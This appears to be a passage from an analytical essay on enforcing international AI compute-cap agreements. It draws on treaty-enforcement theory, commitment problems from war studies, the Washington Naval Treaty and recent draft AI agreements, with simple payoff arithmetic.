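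The limit exists because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In the approximate payoff function in the paper's appendix, the one-period gain from cheating rises with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples the gain. The benefit of the treaty, which the punishment takes away, at first grows roughly in proportion to the cut. When cuts are very small, the temptation is tiny and almost any threat is enough to deter cheating. This may be why shallow treaties run smoothly with no visible enforcement.

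The figure of 37.19 per cent depends on payoffs chosen for illustration, so it is no guide to real tariffs. The model also assumes that the other state notices cheating by the next period. That is realistic for tariffs, which importers pay at the border, but much less so for an AI training run.

A sufficient penalty takes away at least as much as the violator gained, which may differ greatly from the harm to the victim. Downs compares two states that could save money by ignoring a pollution treaty. Deterring the one that would save $20 million takes a larger threat than deterring the one that would save $2 million, whatever the damage to their neighbours. But international law mostly ties penalties to the harm. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, and the WTO limits retaliation to trade of equivalent value. A state that broke a compute cap might gain a great deal without causing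 harm that others could quantify, so the lawful penalty could be too small to deter it.

Governments sometimes want weak penalties. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, leaders generally gained from free trade, but they knew they might want to protect an industry in a bad recession. They could not predict when this would happen, and they feared that rivals would abuse an explicit exception. Downs thinks they therefore settled for penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough to accept in an emergency. A government that suspected it might one day need to exceed a compute cap would have the same reason to keep penalties low.

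### Whether violations are honest mistakes

Chayes and Chayes believe that most violations come from vague texts and weak administration. If so, threatening penalties would not address the cause. Downs answers that governments partly control both. Negotiators often leave a clause vague because they could not agree on anything clearer, so a later attempt to clarify it will run into the same disagreement. Governments also decide how much money and attention their own regulators get. And if a treaty body responds to each breach with aid, other states may conclude that a breach has no serious consequences.

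Some past violations were plainly deliberate. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the warships of the main naval powers from 1923. According to research cited by Downs and colleagues, one Japanese and one Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The treaty's vagueness about what counted as a naval base can't explain the oversized cruisers. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged them from acting on the ones they knew about or suspected. The rich countries in eleven international fishing commissions could have policed their own boats, but they saw little point while other countries' fishermen were likely to ignore the limits.

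The tanker rules that Chayes and Chayes admire also carried a penalty. Port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine. The rules introduced the threat of detention together with the ballast-tank requirement, so it is hard to know how well visible equipment would have worked alone.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as enforcement. International lawyers usually look for it in a treaty's text. Downs counts anything that makes cheating less profitable, including a cancelled loan, exclusion from other agreements or a tacit expectation of retaliation. Chayes and Chayes think a Soviet breach of the ABM Treaty would have provoked a hostile American reaction, which is enforcement by Downs's definition. The two sides therefore disagree less about informal penalties than about whether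 a treaty needs to specify penalties in advance.

### Depth and penalties in real treaties

Downs reports that he and his colleagues tested the theory on the fifty multilateral environmental agreements in a UN register that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. Ten referred to specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement, and the other five were too ambiguous to classify with confidence. They scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

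The correlation is strong, but it can't establish that penalties made deep cooperation possible. The researchers measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since each agreement was signed, but this counts changes that would have happened anyway, which the concept of depth was meant to exclude. Governments may also attach penalties to the agreements they already care most about. Downs calls the measure crude and recommends "a healthy dose of skepticism". A better test would compare deep agreements that differed only in their enforcement, but he thinks there are too few deep agreements without penalties. The correlation is better evidence of what governments believe, since they seem to want penalties before they make demanding commitments.

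Trade law developed in the same direction. The GATT let the losing side in a dispute block the ruling, and its members used authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper trade commitments in the early 1990s, they also set deadlines for rulings and made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Downs concludes from the negotiating history that states would not have accepted the commitments without the stronger procedure.

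The managerial school points out that treaty bodies rarely punish anyone. This proves little about whether penalties matter, because governments don't have to carry out a threat that deters violations. Negotiated settlements are also ambiguous evidence, since a state may have compromised because it expected to lose a formal case.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a more recent meta-analysis of 224 studies, which covers many more kinds of treaty. Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. In these fields, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, were the only design choice that seemed to improve results. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and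 transparency did not, which counts against the managerial approach because it relies heavily on transparency. But effects were larger when studies measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves change how governments behave, which is closer to the managerial view.

### A compute cap in numbers

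Suppose a state secretly trains a model above a compute cap. Let g be what it gains in each period before the others find out, and let L be the number of periods that takes. After that, the others punish it, and it is worse off by l in each period than if it had complied. Assume for now that the punishment is permanent. With a discount factor d, the gains add up to g(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) and the losses to l·d^L/(1 − d). The term 1 − d cancels, so compliance pays when

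g(1 − d^L) ≤ l·d^L

The table sets d at 0.95 and l at 1, and gives the largest gain per period at which the threat would still deter a violation. The last two columns relax assumptions that favour deterrence. In one, the others forgive the violator after twelve periods. In the other, the violator keeps gaining g after detection, and the penalty of 1 is set against that gain.

| Periods before detection (L) | Permanent punishment | Punishment for twelve periods | Permanent punishment, but the gain continues |
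|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 8.7 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

If the others detect the violation after one period, the threat deters any gain up to 19 times the penalty. The limit falls to about 2.8 times the penalty if detection takes six periods, and to 1.2 times if it takes twelve. Time that governments spend arguing over the evidence or agreeing on a penalty also counts towards L, because the violator keeps gaining in the meantime.

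The last column is probably the most relevant to AI. A state that cheats on tariffs stops benefiting once its partners raise theirs, but a state that breaks the rules by training a powerful model still has the model after it is caught, and could use it for research or weapons. Even if the violation is detected quickly, the harm from punishment in each period has to exceed the benefit of using the model in that period. This makes a strong case for penalties that stop the violator from using the model, if such penalties are feasible.

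The numbers depend heavily on how long a period is. If it is a month, a government with a discount factor of 0.95 is very impatient and values a benefit a year away at 54 per cent of the same benefit now. A leader who expected AI to transform the economy or the military balance within a few years might be that impatient. If a period is a year, the same threat would deter a gain 19 times the penalty even if detection took a full year. So anyone who argues that slow detection would make a cap fail also has to argue that governments are impatient, that the punishment will be short or that the gain will last.

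Detection is also a matter of chance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause frontier AI development. In its illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both comply. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, but 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is then enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because cheating yields about 2.5 on average, the same as complying. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that feared catastrophe from even one successful violation might want a much higher chance of timely detection than deterrence requires.

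In Gan's model, unlike the tariff model, the response also has a deadline. Available computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a trailing country starts cheating, the faster it could catch up with the leader. In his example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years later. The amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating therefore roughly doubles over those two years. Gan acknowledges that some of the payoffs are not based on evidence, so the dates are only illustrative.

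It is also unclear what the penalty would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), one of the few works to address this directly, notes a shortage of concrete proposals and takes severe economic sanctions as a baseline. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests trade restrictions, revoked computing licences and chips that deactivate themselves when someone exceeds the cap. Unlike most of these penalties, deactivation would directly cut the violator's gain, and it would not depend on a government being willing to act.

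### Who does the punishing

A state that imposes penalties usually loses something itself. Suppose a violation causes each of ten states to lose 3 units, and any one of them could end it by imposing sanctions, but would lose 5 units by doing so. The violation causes a total loss of 30, so the sanctions would benefit the group. But no state would accept a loss of 5 to avoid a loss of 3, and each would prefer that another state impose the sanctions. This is a free-rider problem, and it gets worse as an agreement gains members and each one's share of the benefit shrinks.

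*The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson, 2009) explains when a state will punish a violation anyway. The state compares the harm it would suffer from letting the violation stand with the material cost of sanctions. If the sanctions would cost more, it does nothing. Otherwise, it still has to consider whether other states will see the sanctions as bullying and penalize it politically. A state with a large enough stake will act despite such opposition. In the example above, a state that stood to lose 8 would bear the cost of 5 by itself.

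The response to American tariffs in 2025 shows how hard collective punishment can be. *An Alliance for Open Trade* (Hinz, Head and colleagues, 2025) treats the tariffs as violations of WTO rules. By mid-July, four months into the trade war, only China and Canada had retaliated, according to The Irish Times' *Trump reaps $50bn tariff haul as world ‘chickens out’* (2025). Other governments feared that retaliating would bring higher tariffs, and European officials also worried about losing American support for Ukraine. In the second quarter, the United States collected $47 billion more in customs revenue than it had a year earlier.

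Joint action would have been more effective. In a simulation by Hinz and colleagues, a 20 per cent retaliatory tariff by the European Union, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and South Korea raised the first-year cost of the trade war to the United States by 34 per cent compared with no retaliation. A member that retaliated alone would have lost about as much as in the joint case, and usually more, while doing far less damage. But CITP's *Stronger together than apart* (2025), from a British trade policy research centre, warned that each country would be tempted to leave the group and seek its own deal. More than fifty countries had reportedly approached Washington within a week of the main announcement.

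A breach of a compute cap might provoke a firmer response, because the stakes could be higher. In Gan's example, a country that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting its own programme and 0.6 by waiting, so it is better off carrying out its threat to restart. With only two countries, neither can leave enforcement to someone else. However, a third country without a frontier programme has nothing to restart and would have to rely on sanctions or its larger partners.

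*The Closing Window* (2026) raises the possibility that stopping a violator could require military force in extreme cases, and that leaders might be unwilling to use it. It adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to punish violators. That seems right for leaders who accepted the cap because they feared AI itself, but less convincing for governments that joined under pressure or in exchange for trade benefits.

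Domestic politics also affects the choice of penalty. *The Credibility Imperative* argues that trade retaliation is easy to maintain because it gives domestic interest groups a reason to watch for violations and press for a response. In AI, developers who wanted to train larger models might lobby to abandon the cap after a rival's breach, while chipmakers would probably lobby against export bans, which cost them sales. The easiest penalty to get through domestic politics may therefore be abandoning the cap, which would end the agreement.

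An institution can make it easier for states to punish a violation without imposing the punishment itself. Thompson argues that if an international body clarifies the rule and confirms the breach, other states are more likely to see sanctions as legitimate. They may also share the cost, as many governments did when the United States, with the UN Security Council's backing, led the effort to reverse Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. He concludes that the managerial and enforcement schools are each partly right, because states do the punishing but well-designed institutions affect whether they are willing to.

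### When retaliation spreads

The managerial school also objects that, even if someone is willing to punish a violation, retaliation can hurt the wrong people. Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist who studied the tanker treaties, points out that if states answer a violation by breaking the same rule, they harm everyone who complied and may barely affect the violator. Chayes and Chayes fear that one act of retaliation will set off another, and that the exchange will do more harm than the original breach. They also doubt the legitimacy of unilateral sanctions, because only major powers can impose them.

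This objection applies strongly to a compute cap. If one state exceeds the cap and three others respond by exceeding it, the world has four unusually powerful models instead of one. Countries with no such models would face the added danger even though they complied. Downs replies that punishment need not copy the offence. States can impose fines, withhold diplomatic contact or suspend cooperation on something else. These penalties are easier to aim at the violator, although an export ban on chips would still hurt firms in compliant countries.

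False alarms add to the danger. If a state wrongly believes that another has cheated, its retaliation may look like the first violation and provoke a real one. Downs recommends requiring stronger evidence before anyone punishes, and larger penalties to compensate. But gathering evidence takes time. If it lengthened the delay in the compute example from six periods to twelve, the penalty would have to be nearly 2.4 times as large to deter the same gain.

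Downs and colleagues concede that neither management nor enforcement has been the main source of international cooperation. They think changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. American chemical companies, for example, developed substitutes for CFCs, which reduced the cost of giving them up. Technology can also increase the temptation to cheat, and they thought cheaper nuclear weapons were already weakening the non-proliferation regime. Technical progress may weaken an AI agreement in a similar way. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, warn that dangerous capabilities may come to require less computing power, so more actors would be able to violate an agreement. Past what they call the "enforcement breaking point", the computing threshold would be too low for a given policy to police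 effectively, however severe the penalty.

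## The view that shifts in power break agreements

A penalty that deters violations when states sign an agreement may be too small ten years later. By then one party may be richer or better armed, so sanctions hurt it less and it has more to gain by acting alone. If the other parties expect this, they may act before it happens. On this view, agreements are most at risk during a power shift, a change in states' relative strength that alters what each could gain by force, pressure or leaving an agreement. The argument comes from research on why wars start and applies to treaties with some adjustments.

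### Promises that will not hold later

War is puzzling because fighting destroys things that both sides want. If two states expect the same outcome from a war, they could divide the stakes accordingly without fighting. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders may still fail to do this. They may hide their real strength or resolve to get a better deal. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it and no outside authority can enforce it.

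A growing state creates this problem without meaning to. It can offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it will be able to demand better ones, and its rival will have to give way. A rival that foresees this may fight while it is still stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. It need not suspect the rising state of bad motives either, since even a government that wants to avoid war will tend to use the bargaining power it gains.

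German leaders reasoned partly in this way in 1914. They feared that Russia, which was arming quickly, would soon be strong enough to push its interests in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. The fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not claim that it caused the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

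The problem can also arise when states bargain over something that is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it did not trust him not to demand more once he had them, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. An AI agreement could raise the same worry if, for example, the leading country had to supply advanced chips to others in return for their consent.

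### A two-period example

Suppose two states have to divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight, the winner keeps all the prizes that remain. The declining state would win a fight today with probability 0.8, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.2. Attacking now is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 to it.

By tomorrow the declining state's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.2, and fighting would reduce the rising state's payoff by 0.1. The rising state could then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting over tomorrow's prize, so it would refuse any peaceful division that gave it less. That leaves at most 0.3 for the declining state. Even if the rising state gives up all of today's prize, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to the declining state, so it attacks.

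If the rising state also loses 0.1 by fighting today, the war is worth only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to it. Both states would do better with a deal that gave the declining state 1.5 and the rising state 0.5 than by fighting. But under that deal the rising state would have to accept 0.5 tomorrow, when it could get 0.7 by fighting.

A deal is possible when the shift is smaller. If the declining state's chance of winning tomorrow is 0.5, the rising state can expect only 0.4 from a fight. The declining state can then get up to 0.6 tomorrow and 1.6 in total, which is more than 1.4. It breaks even when its chance of winning tomorrow is 0.3.

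The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for when bargaining must break down:

d·M₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ is what the rising state could secure by force at a given time, M₂ is what the declining state could secure, B is the total value to be divided, and d is the discount factor. The left side is how much the rising state's position improves from one period to the next, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. In the example, which has no discounting, the rising state's position improves from 0.3 to 0.7, a shift of 0.4. Fighting today would waste only 2 − (0.3 + 1.4) = 0.3, so the shift is too large. If the declining state still has an even chance tomorrow, the shift is only 0.1.

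### How leaving a treaty differs from going to war

Powell's condition applies to war and to any other case in which someone can use power to lock in a share of future benefits, even though doing so destroys some of them. His other examples are coups and politicians who design an agency so that their opponents cannot later control it. Leaving a treaty may or may not lock anything in. In the two-period example, the winner of a fight keeps everything from then on, and the loser's prospects no longer matter. But a state that abandons an arms limit normally gets only a head start. Its rival remains, is now free to build as well, and may be better at it.

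Leaving a treaty also destroys much less than fighting does, and it may be lawful if the state gives notice. This makes a treaty more fragile in one way, because when a breakdown would destroy little, the right side of Powell's condition is small and a modest shift in power can cause one. But the breakdown also does less harm, and the same states can negotiate a new treaty afterwards.

A declining state might leave the agreement early, while its head start is still worth something, or a rising state might leave later, because the terms no longer match its strength.

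AI could make the two cases more alike. If the first state to build a far more capable system gained a lasting advantage, breaking a compute cap to build it would be close to what Powell means by locking in. If other states could catch up within a year or two, breaking the cap would look more like the start of an ordinary arms race.

### When the penalty weakens

The main change for the rising state is how much it stands to lose by violating the agreement. Suppose that a violator gains once and then loses 1 in each of the next four periods. With the discount factor of 0.95 from the earlier arithmetic on compliance, those losses are worth about 3.5 at the time of the violation, so the threat of sanctions deters any one-period gain up to 3.5. If the state comes to depend less on its partners and loses only 0.3 per period from the same sanctions, the limit falls to about 1.1. The threat then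 no longer deters a violation that gains the state 2, although it did at first.

This can happen even if the agreement's text and the government's intentions stay the same. For instance, a country that once imported its most advanced chips may learn to make them. An export ban that would have stopped its largest projects then does little more than raise their cost. Longer sanctions could in principle make up the difference, but at 0.3 per period they would have to last nineteen periods instead of four to deter the original gain of 3.5, and governments find it hard to keep up sanctions for that long.

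The other parties can make the same calculation. If they expect the penalty to stop working in five years, they have a reason to leave in the fourth year, or to refuse to sign. A treaty can therefore fail before the power shift happens.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a useful test because it capped a military technology among rivals whose relative strength was changing. It limited the capital ships (the largest warships) of the United States, Britain and Japan to a tonnage ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller allowances for France and Italy. Japanese strategists doubted they could win a war in the Pacific with three-fifths of the American tonnage. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan accepted the ratio once the Americans and British had agreed to limit fortifications on Pacific islands. An American fleet sailing west would then have no strong forward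 bases and arrive weaker.

For some years Japan's real position was better than the ratio suggests, partly because Congress was slow to pay for new ships. In the 1920s Congress authorised eight large cruisers but at first funded only two. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships. It allowed Japan 72.2 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers in 1935. The figure would then fall as the United States finished its last permitted ships, but would still be above 60 per cent in 1938. Many Japanese admirals regarded 70 per cent as the minimum for safety. In 1934 President Franklin D. Roosevelt persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred new ships and over a thousand aircraft.

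Japan's timing fits the theory well. It demanded equality with the other two navies, and when they refused, it gave notice at the end of December 1934. Article XXIII of the treaty, reproduced by Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, kept the limits in force until 31 December 1936 and let any one party end them for all with two years' notice. Japan's notice therefore ended the limits at the earliest date the text allowed. Its delegates walked out of the last naval conference in January 1936. That month *Naval Policy*, a press report in Papers Past, quoted a Japanese spokesman who called the Washington ratio unfair and said that American building up to the treaty limits was causing unease in Japan.

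But leaving the treaty did not secure Japan's position, and the treaty's end freed the United States to fortify its Pacific islands. Osachi Hamaguchi, the prime minister who secured the London treaty, had warned in 1930 that Japan could not win an arms race. In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, Costlow (2022) draws the lesson from this case that a state's capacity to produce weapons matters greatly, as well as the weapons it already has. A government that reasoned as Powell's model assumes would have seen that Japan's position was likely to worsen faster without the limits than with them.

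Other explanations point to causes inside Japan. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to show that opposition to arms limits was strong and growing among officers during the 1920s, well before Roosevelt's programme. One of its leaders, Vice Admiral Kanji Kato, swore that "war with America starts today" when Japan accepted the 60 per cent ratio. A gunman shot Hamaguchi weeks after he won approval for the London treaty, and he later died. In December 1934 a newspaper report in Papers Past mentioned rumours of a plot against Keisuke Okada, by then prime minister, over the delay in denouncing the Washington treaty.

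The political scientist Lionel Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, combines the two kinds of explanation. He argues that the navy acted rationally as an institution, because its duty was to oppose limits that endangered the country, and the limits did so by the mid-1930s. The government should still have put diplomacy first, but it failed to because of flaws in the relations between civilian leaders and the armed forces that dated from the nineteenth century. Meiji University's *Workshop with Dr. Lionel Fatton* (2017) summarises his view that Japan overreacted to a limited American threat.

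Money and status mattered too. By the mid-1930s governments had come to think that public spending revived an economy, even if it went on warships, so the savings from arms limits appealed to them much less. Fleets had become a measure of national rank, so Japan was less willing to accept an unequal ratio and the other powers were more reluctant to grant it equality.

The shift in naval power probably made the Japanese navy's case easier to make around 1934, while domestic politics explains why civilian leaders did not refuse it. We can learn less from the episode about penalties, because the treaty had none for a party that gave proper notice. American and British leaders made little effort to keep Japan in because they were confident of winning any race that followed. Nobody tried a better ratio or a real penalty for leaving, though either might have changed the outcome.

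### The American lead in AI

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the commitment problem to AI. They consider what might happen if the United States built AI systems that outperformed people at almost all cognitive tasks well before any other country did. In the extreme case, it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way through every kind of power and stay in that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not sure this is possible, but they worry that a rival government might believe it is and attack first. They therefore ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival.

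They identify two difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that the United States must still have reason to keep a promise after it has become far stronger. A financial loss that would be painful today might be trivial after years of AI-driven growth, and other countries' disapproval might matter much less. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions may change. A new president may want different things from the one who made the promise, and the same leader's aims may change as dominance comes within reach. Rivals could therefore believe everything the present government told them and still have reason to worry. This problem adds to the one Fearon describes, which arises even if motives never change.

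The usual ways of backing up a promise work poorly against either difficulty. A government can make a public pledge so that breaking it would damage its reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and foreign governments can only retaliate if the United States still needs them for something. Treaty penalties have the same weakness.

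A government could also try to show that it is sincere by spending money or accepting some other immediate loss. Patell and Guest think this would fail because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an attack than a restrained one, so it would willingly accept the same loss. Alternatively, a government could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise. This would give it a reason to keep the promise, provided the assets were worth more than what it could gain by dominating its rivals.

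The most complete reassurance would come from AI systems that could not, or would not, help to attack other countries. Rivals would then need to confirm that every system they knew about was restricted in this way, that no others existed, and that a restricted system could not help design an unrestricted successor. Patell and Guest conclude that no single measure is likely to be enough, although several together might be.

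How close such a shift might be depends partly on how far ahead the United States is. Based on Emberson's 2026 estimate, Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American models are about seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest country. Such comparisons can miss models that companies keep for internal use. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that outsiders can estimate a country's data centre capacity from satellite images, but that finding out what its AI can do is much harder.

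The size of the lead also does not determine what a country could do with it. In Delaney's personal judgement, a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more likely than not to gain a decisive advantage. A reader who had looked into the question replied with a personal estimate of below 10 per cent, because even a superintelligent system would struggle to remove a rival's ability to strike back.

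A seven-month lead could make either country feel it was in decline. Without an agreement, Chinese leaders might fear that the lead would grow until they could never catch up. A compute cap set near the current frontier might reassure them but alarm American leaders, since China could draw level while American developers waited.

### Slow and uncertain shifts

Many power shifts do not end in war or a broken treaty. The speed of a shift matters as well as its size, because a slow shift gives the declining state more time to enjoy the benefits of peace before its position weakens. Suppose the prize in the example recurs in every period, fighting destroys a fifth of its value, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in equal steps, some deal can hold throughout if the fall takes at least twelve periods, but not if it takes fewer. If the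 whole fall comes in a single jump, the declining state will attack just before it, however much warning it has had. Steady progress in AI would therefore threaten an agreement less than a sudden breakthrough, even if both produced the same shift in power.

Uncertainty about who will gain also helps agreements survive. If, in the two-period example, the first state's chance of winning tomorrow is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, it can get up to 0.3 tomorrow in the bad case and up to 0.9 in the good case. On average, peace is worth up to 1.6 to the state, so a deal is possible again. A deal could survive as long as the state thought the probability of the bad case was no more than five in six.

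Patell and Guest rely on a similar point. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries. If the rival gave each claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put the chance of the outcome it most feared at one in eight. It might also expect any American advantage to be temporary. Modest reassurance could then be enough to prevent an attack. But the uncertainty may not last as long as the treaty. Once it became clear who was pulling ahead, the parties would face the original problem.

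Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on shifts in power that a state causes by investing in weapons. If its rivals could see the whole investment, they could threaten to attack before it made the state stronger, so the state would not start investing. In their model, war therefore requires some uncertainty about whether a shift is under way. For an AI agreement, this means that doubt about what a rival is building now is dangerous, although doubt about what AI will eventually make possible can be calming. Better monitoring would reduce doubt about what rivals are building.

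States can also bargain over the shift in power itself. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to limit the sources of its new strength, or transfer some of them, to avoid being attacked. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains. A compute cap works on the same principle, since it restrains one of the things that might upset the balance. But one country could still pull ahead under a cap because, as Finke points out, better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI.

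### Expiry, review and withdrawal

Treaty drafters can plan for shifts in power that they cannot prevent. An expiry date shortens each party's commitment, so a state that does not trust a rival for fifteen years may trust it for five. A review lets the parties adjust the terms to match their new relative power, and a withdrawal clause lets an unhappy party leave openly instead of cheating.

Each has drawbacks. Developers who expect a cap to expire can spend its last year preparing to exceed it, and a threat to withdraw cooperation under the treaty loses force as the end approaches. A review gives a rising state a fixed date on which to demand more. The London treaty of 1930 required its parties to meet in 1935 to negotiate a replacement, and Japan walked out of that conference. The Washington treaty's two-year notice period gave governments time to look for another arrangement, as the American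 government pointed out in a statement held by the online archive ibiblio, but they did not find one that included Japan.

Withdrawal clauses also have a mixed record. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush cited possible missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states, and the changed situation after the collapse of the Soviet Union. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and many other parties still do not recognise its departure. Even without such a clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to plead a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving, although the conditions are strict. Finke thinks a party to a compute cap might meet them if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members.

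In July 2026, Finke made his own proposal for an agreement on a cap, which NATO members and China would sign but some less capable states would not. It assumes that the parties have no mutual hardware controls for stopping one another's training runs. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover the dangers of AI systems acting outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A party could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

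The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Parties that want to stay ahead must be free of the cap before that country finishes building. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre takes twelve months, but builders completed one frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose four months. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements examined in earlier research.

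Four months' notice may be a poor fit if the danger comes from inside the agreement. A party that planned to leave could prepare in secret, give notice and start a large training run the day the notice expired, leaving its rivals only four months to get ready. A longer period would protect them better, but it would also hold them back while a country outside the agreement was building. Finke chose the length with such a country in mind and would omit the withdrawal clause if none existed, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is an awkward precedent because, although it bound its parties until the end of 1936, a single notice then ended it for everyone. Finke's clause would keep the remaining parties bound after one left, which makes sense if a minor power leaves. If the United States or China left, the other would probably leave too.

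## The view that a strong treaty body is needed

Some scholars want a permanent body that would collect information, interpret the rules and act on violations while an agreement is in force. This would require a high degree of delegation, which is one of three measures of how hard a law is, along with obligation and precision. Expiry dates and withdrawal clauses, by contrast, let states respond to change only by renegotiating the agreement or leaving it.

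Supporters of a strong treaty body have a good argument when the treaty caps computing power, because a fixed cap gets weaker every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, after three years an unchanged cap would permit models as capable as those that needed about 27 times the cap when the parties signed. Someone has to keep lowering the cap, and amending an ordinary treaty can take years because governments must negotiate and then ratify each change.

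Proposals also differ on how much training computation should trigger stricter rules. The thresholds reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up a training run. One proposal would have governments meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while other researchers think it may need revising every couple of months. Diplomats could manage annual revisions, but revising the threshold every couple of months would need full-time staff.

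A standing body could also settle disputes over facts. Other governments are more likely to see sanctions as legitimate if an international body has confirmed the breach, as Thompson argued. Without such a body, governments would rely on their own intelligence agencies, and small countries would often have to trust a larger country's account.

### The 2025 draft agreement

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wrote the draft agreement mentioned above and published it in November 2025. They think superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance. Countries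 must also restrict research that would make training more efficient, because efficiency gains would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the cap.

Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility that the government has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

A staff called the Coalition Technical Body would run the system under a Director-General, who would serve a four-year term, renewable once. An Executive Council would oversee it, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The Council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto a decision of the technical body. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the cap immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. This is a sensible answer to the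 objection that international bodies are too slow, at least while the two governments are cooperating.

The draft gives the other parties little power. They can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect once the Council agrees on it. The United States and China could therefore rewrite the agreement for everyone else. A country that objected could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face military action if it appeared to be working towards superintelligence.

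The drafters defend the small Council by arguing that it reflects who leads in AI and that fewer members can respond faster. They expect critics to say that the agreement would encourage authoritarianism, but reply that the present race is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might end up in control. This argument will convince only readers who think such a system is possible. The drafters also compare their agreement with having none at all, whereas many critics would compare it with one that gave more countries a vote.

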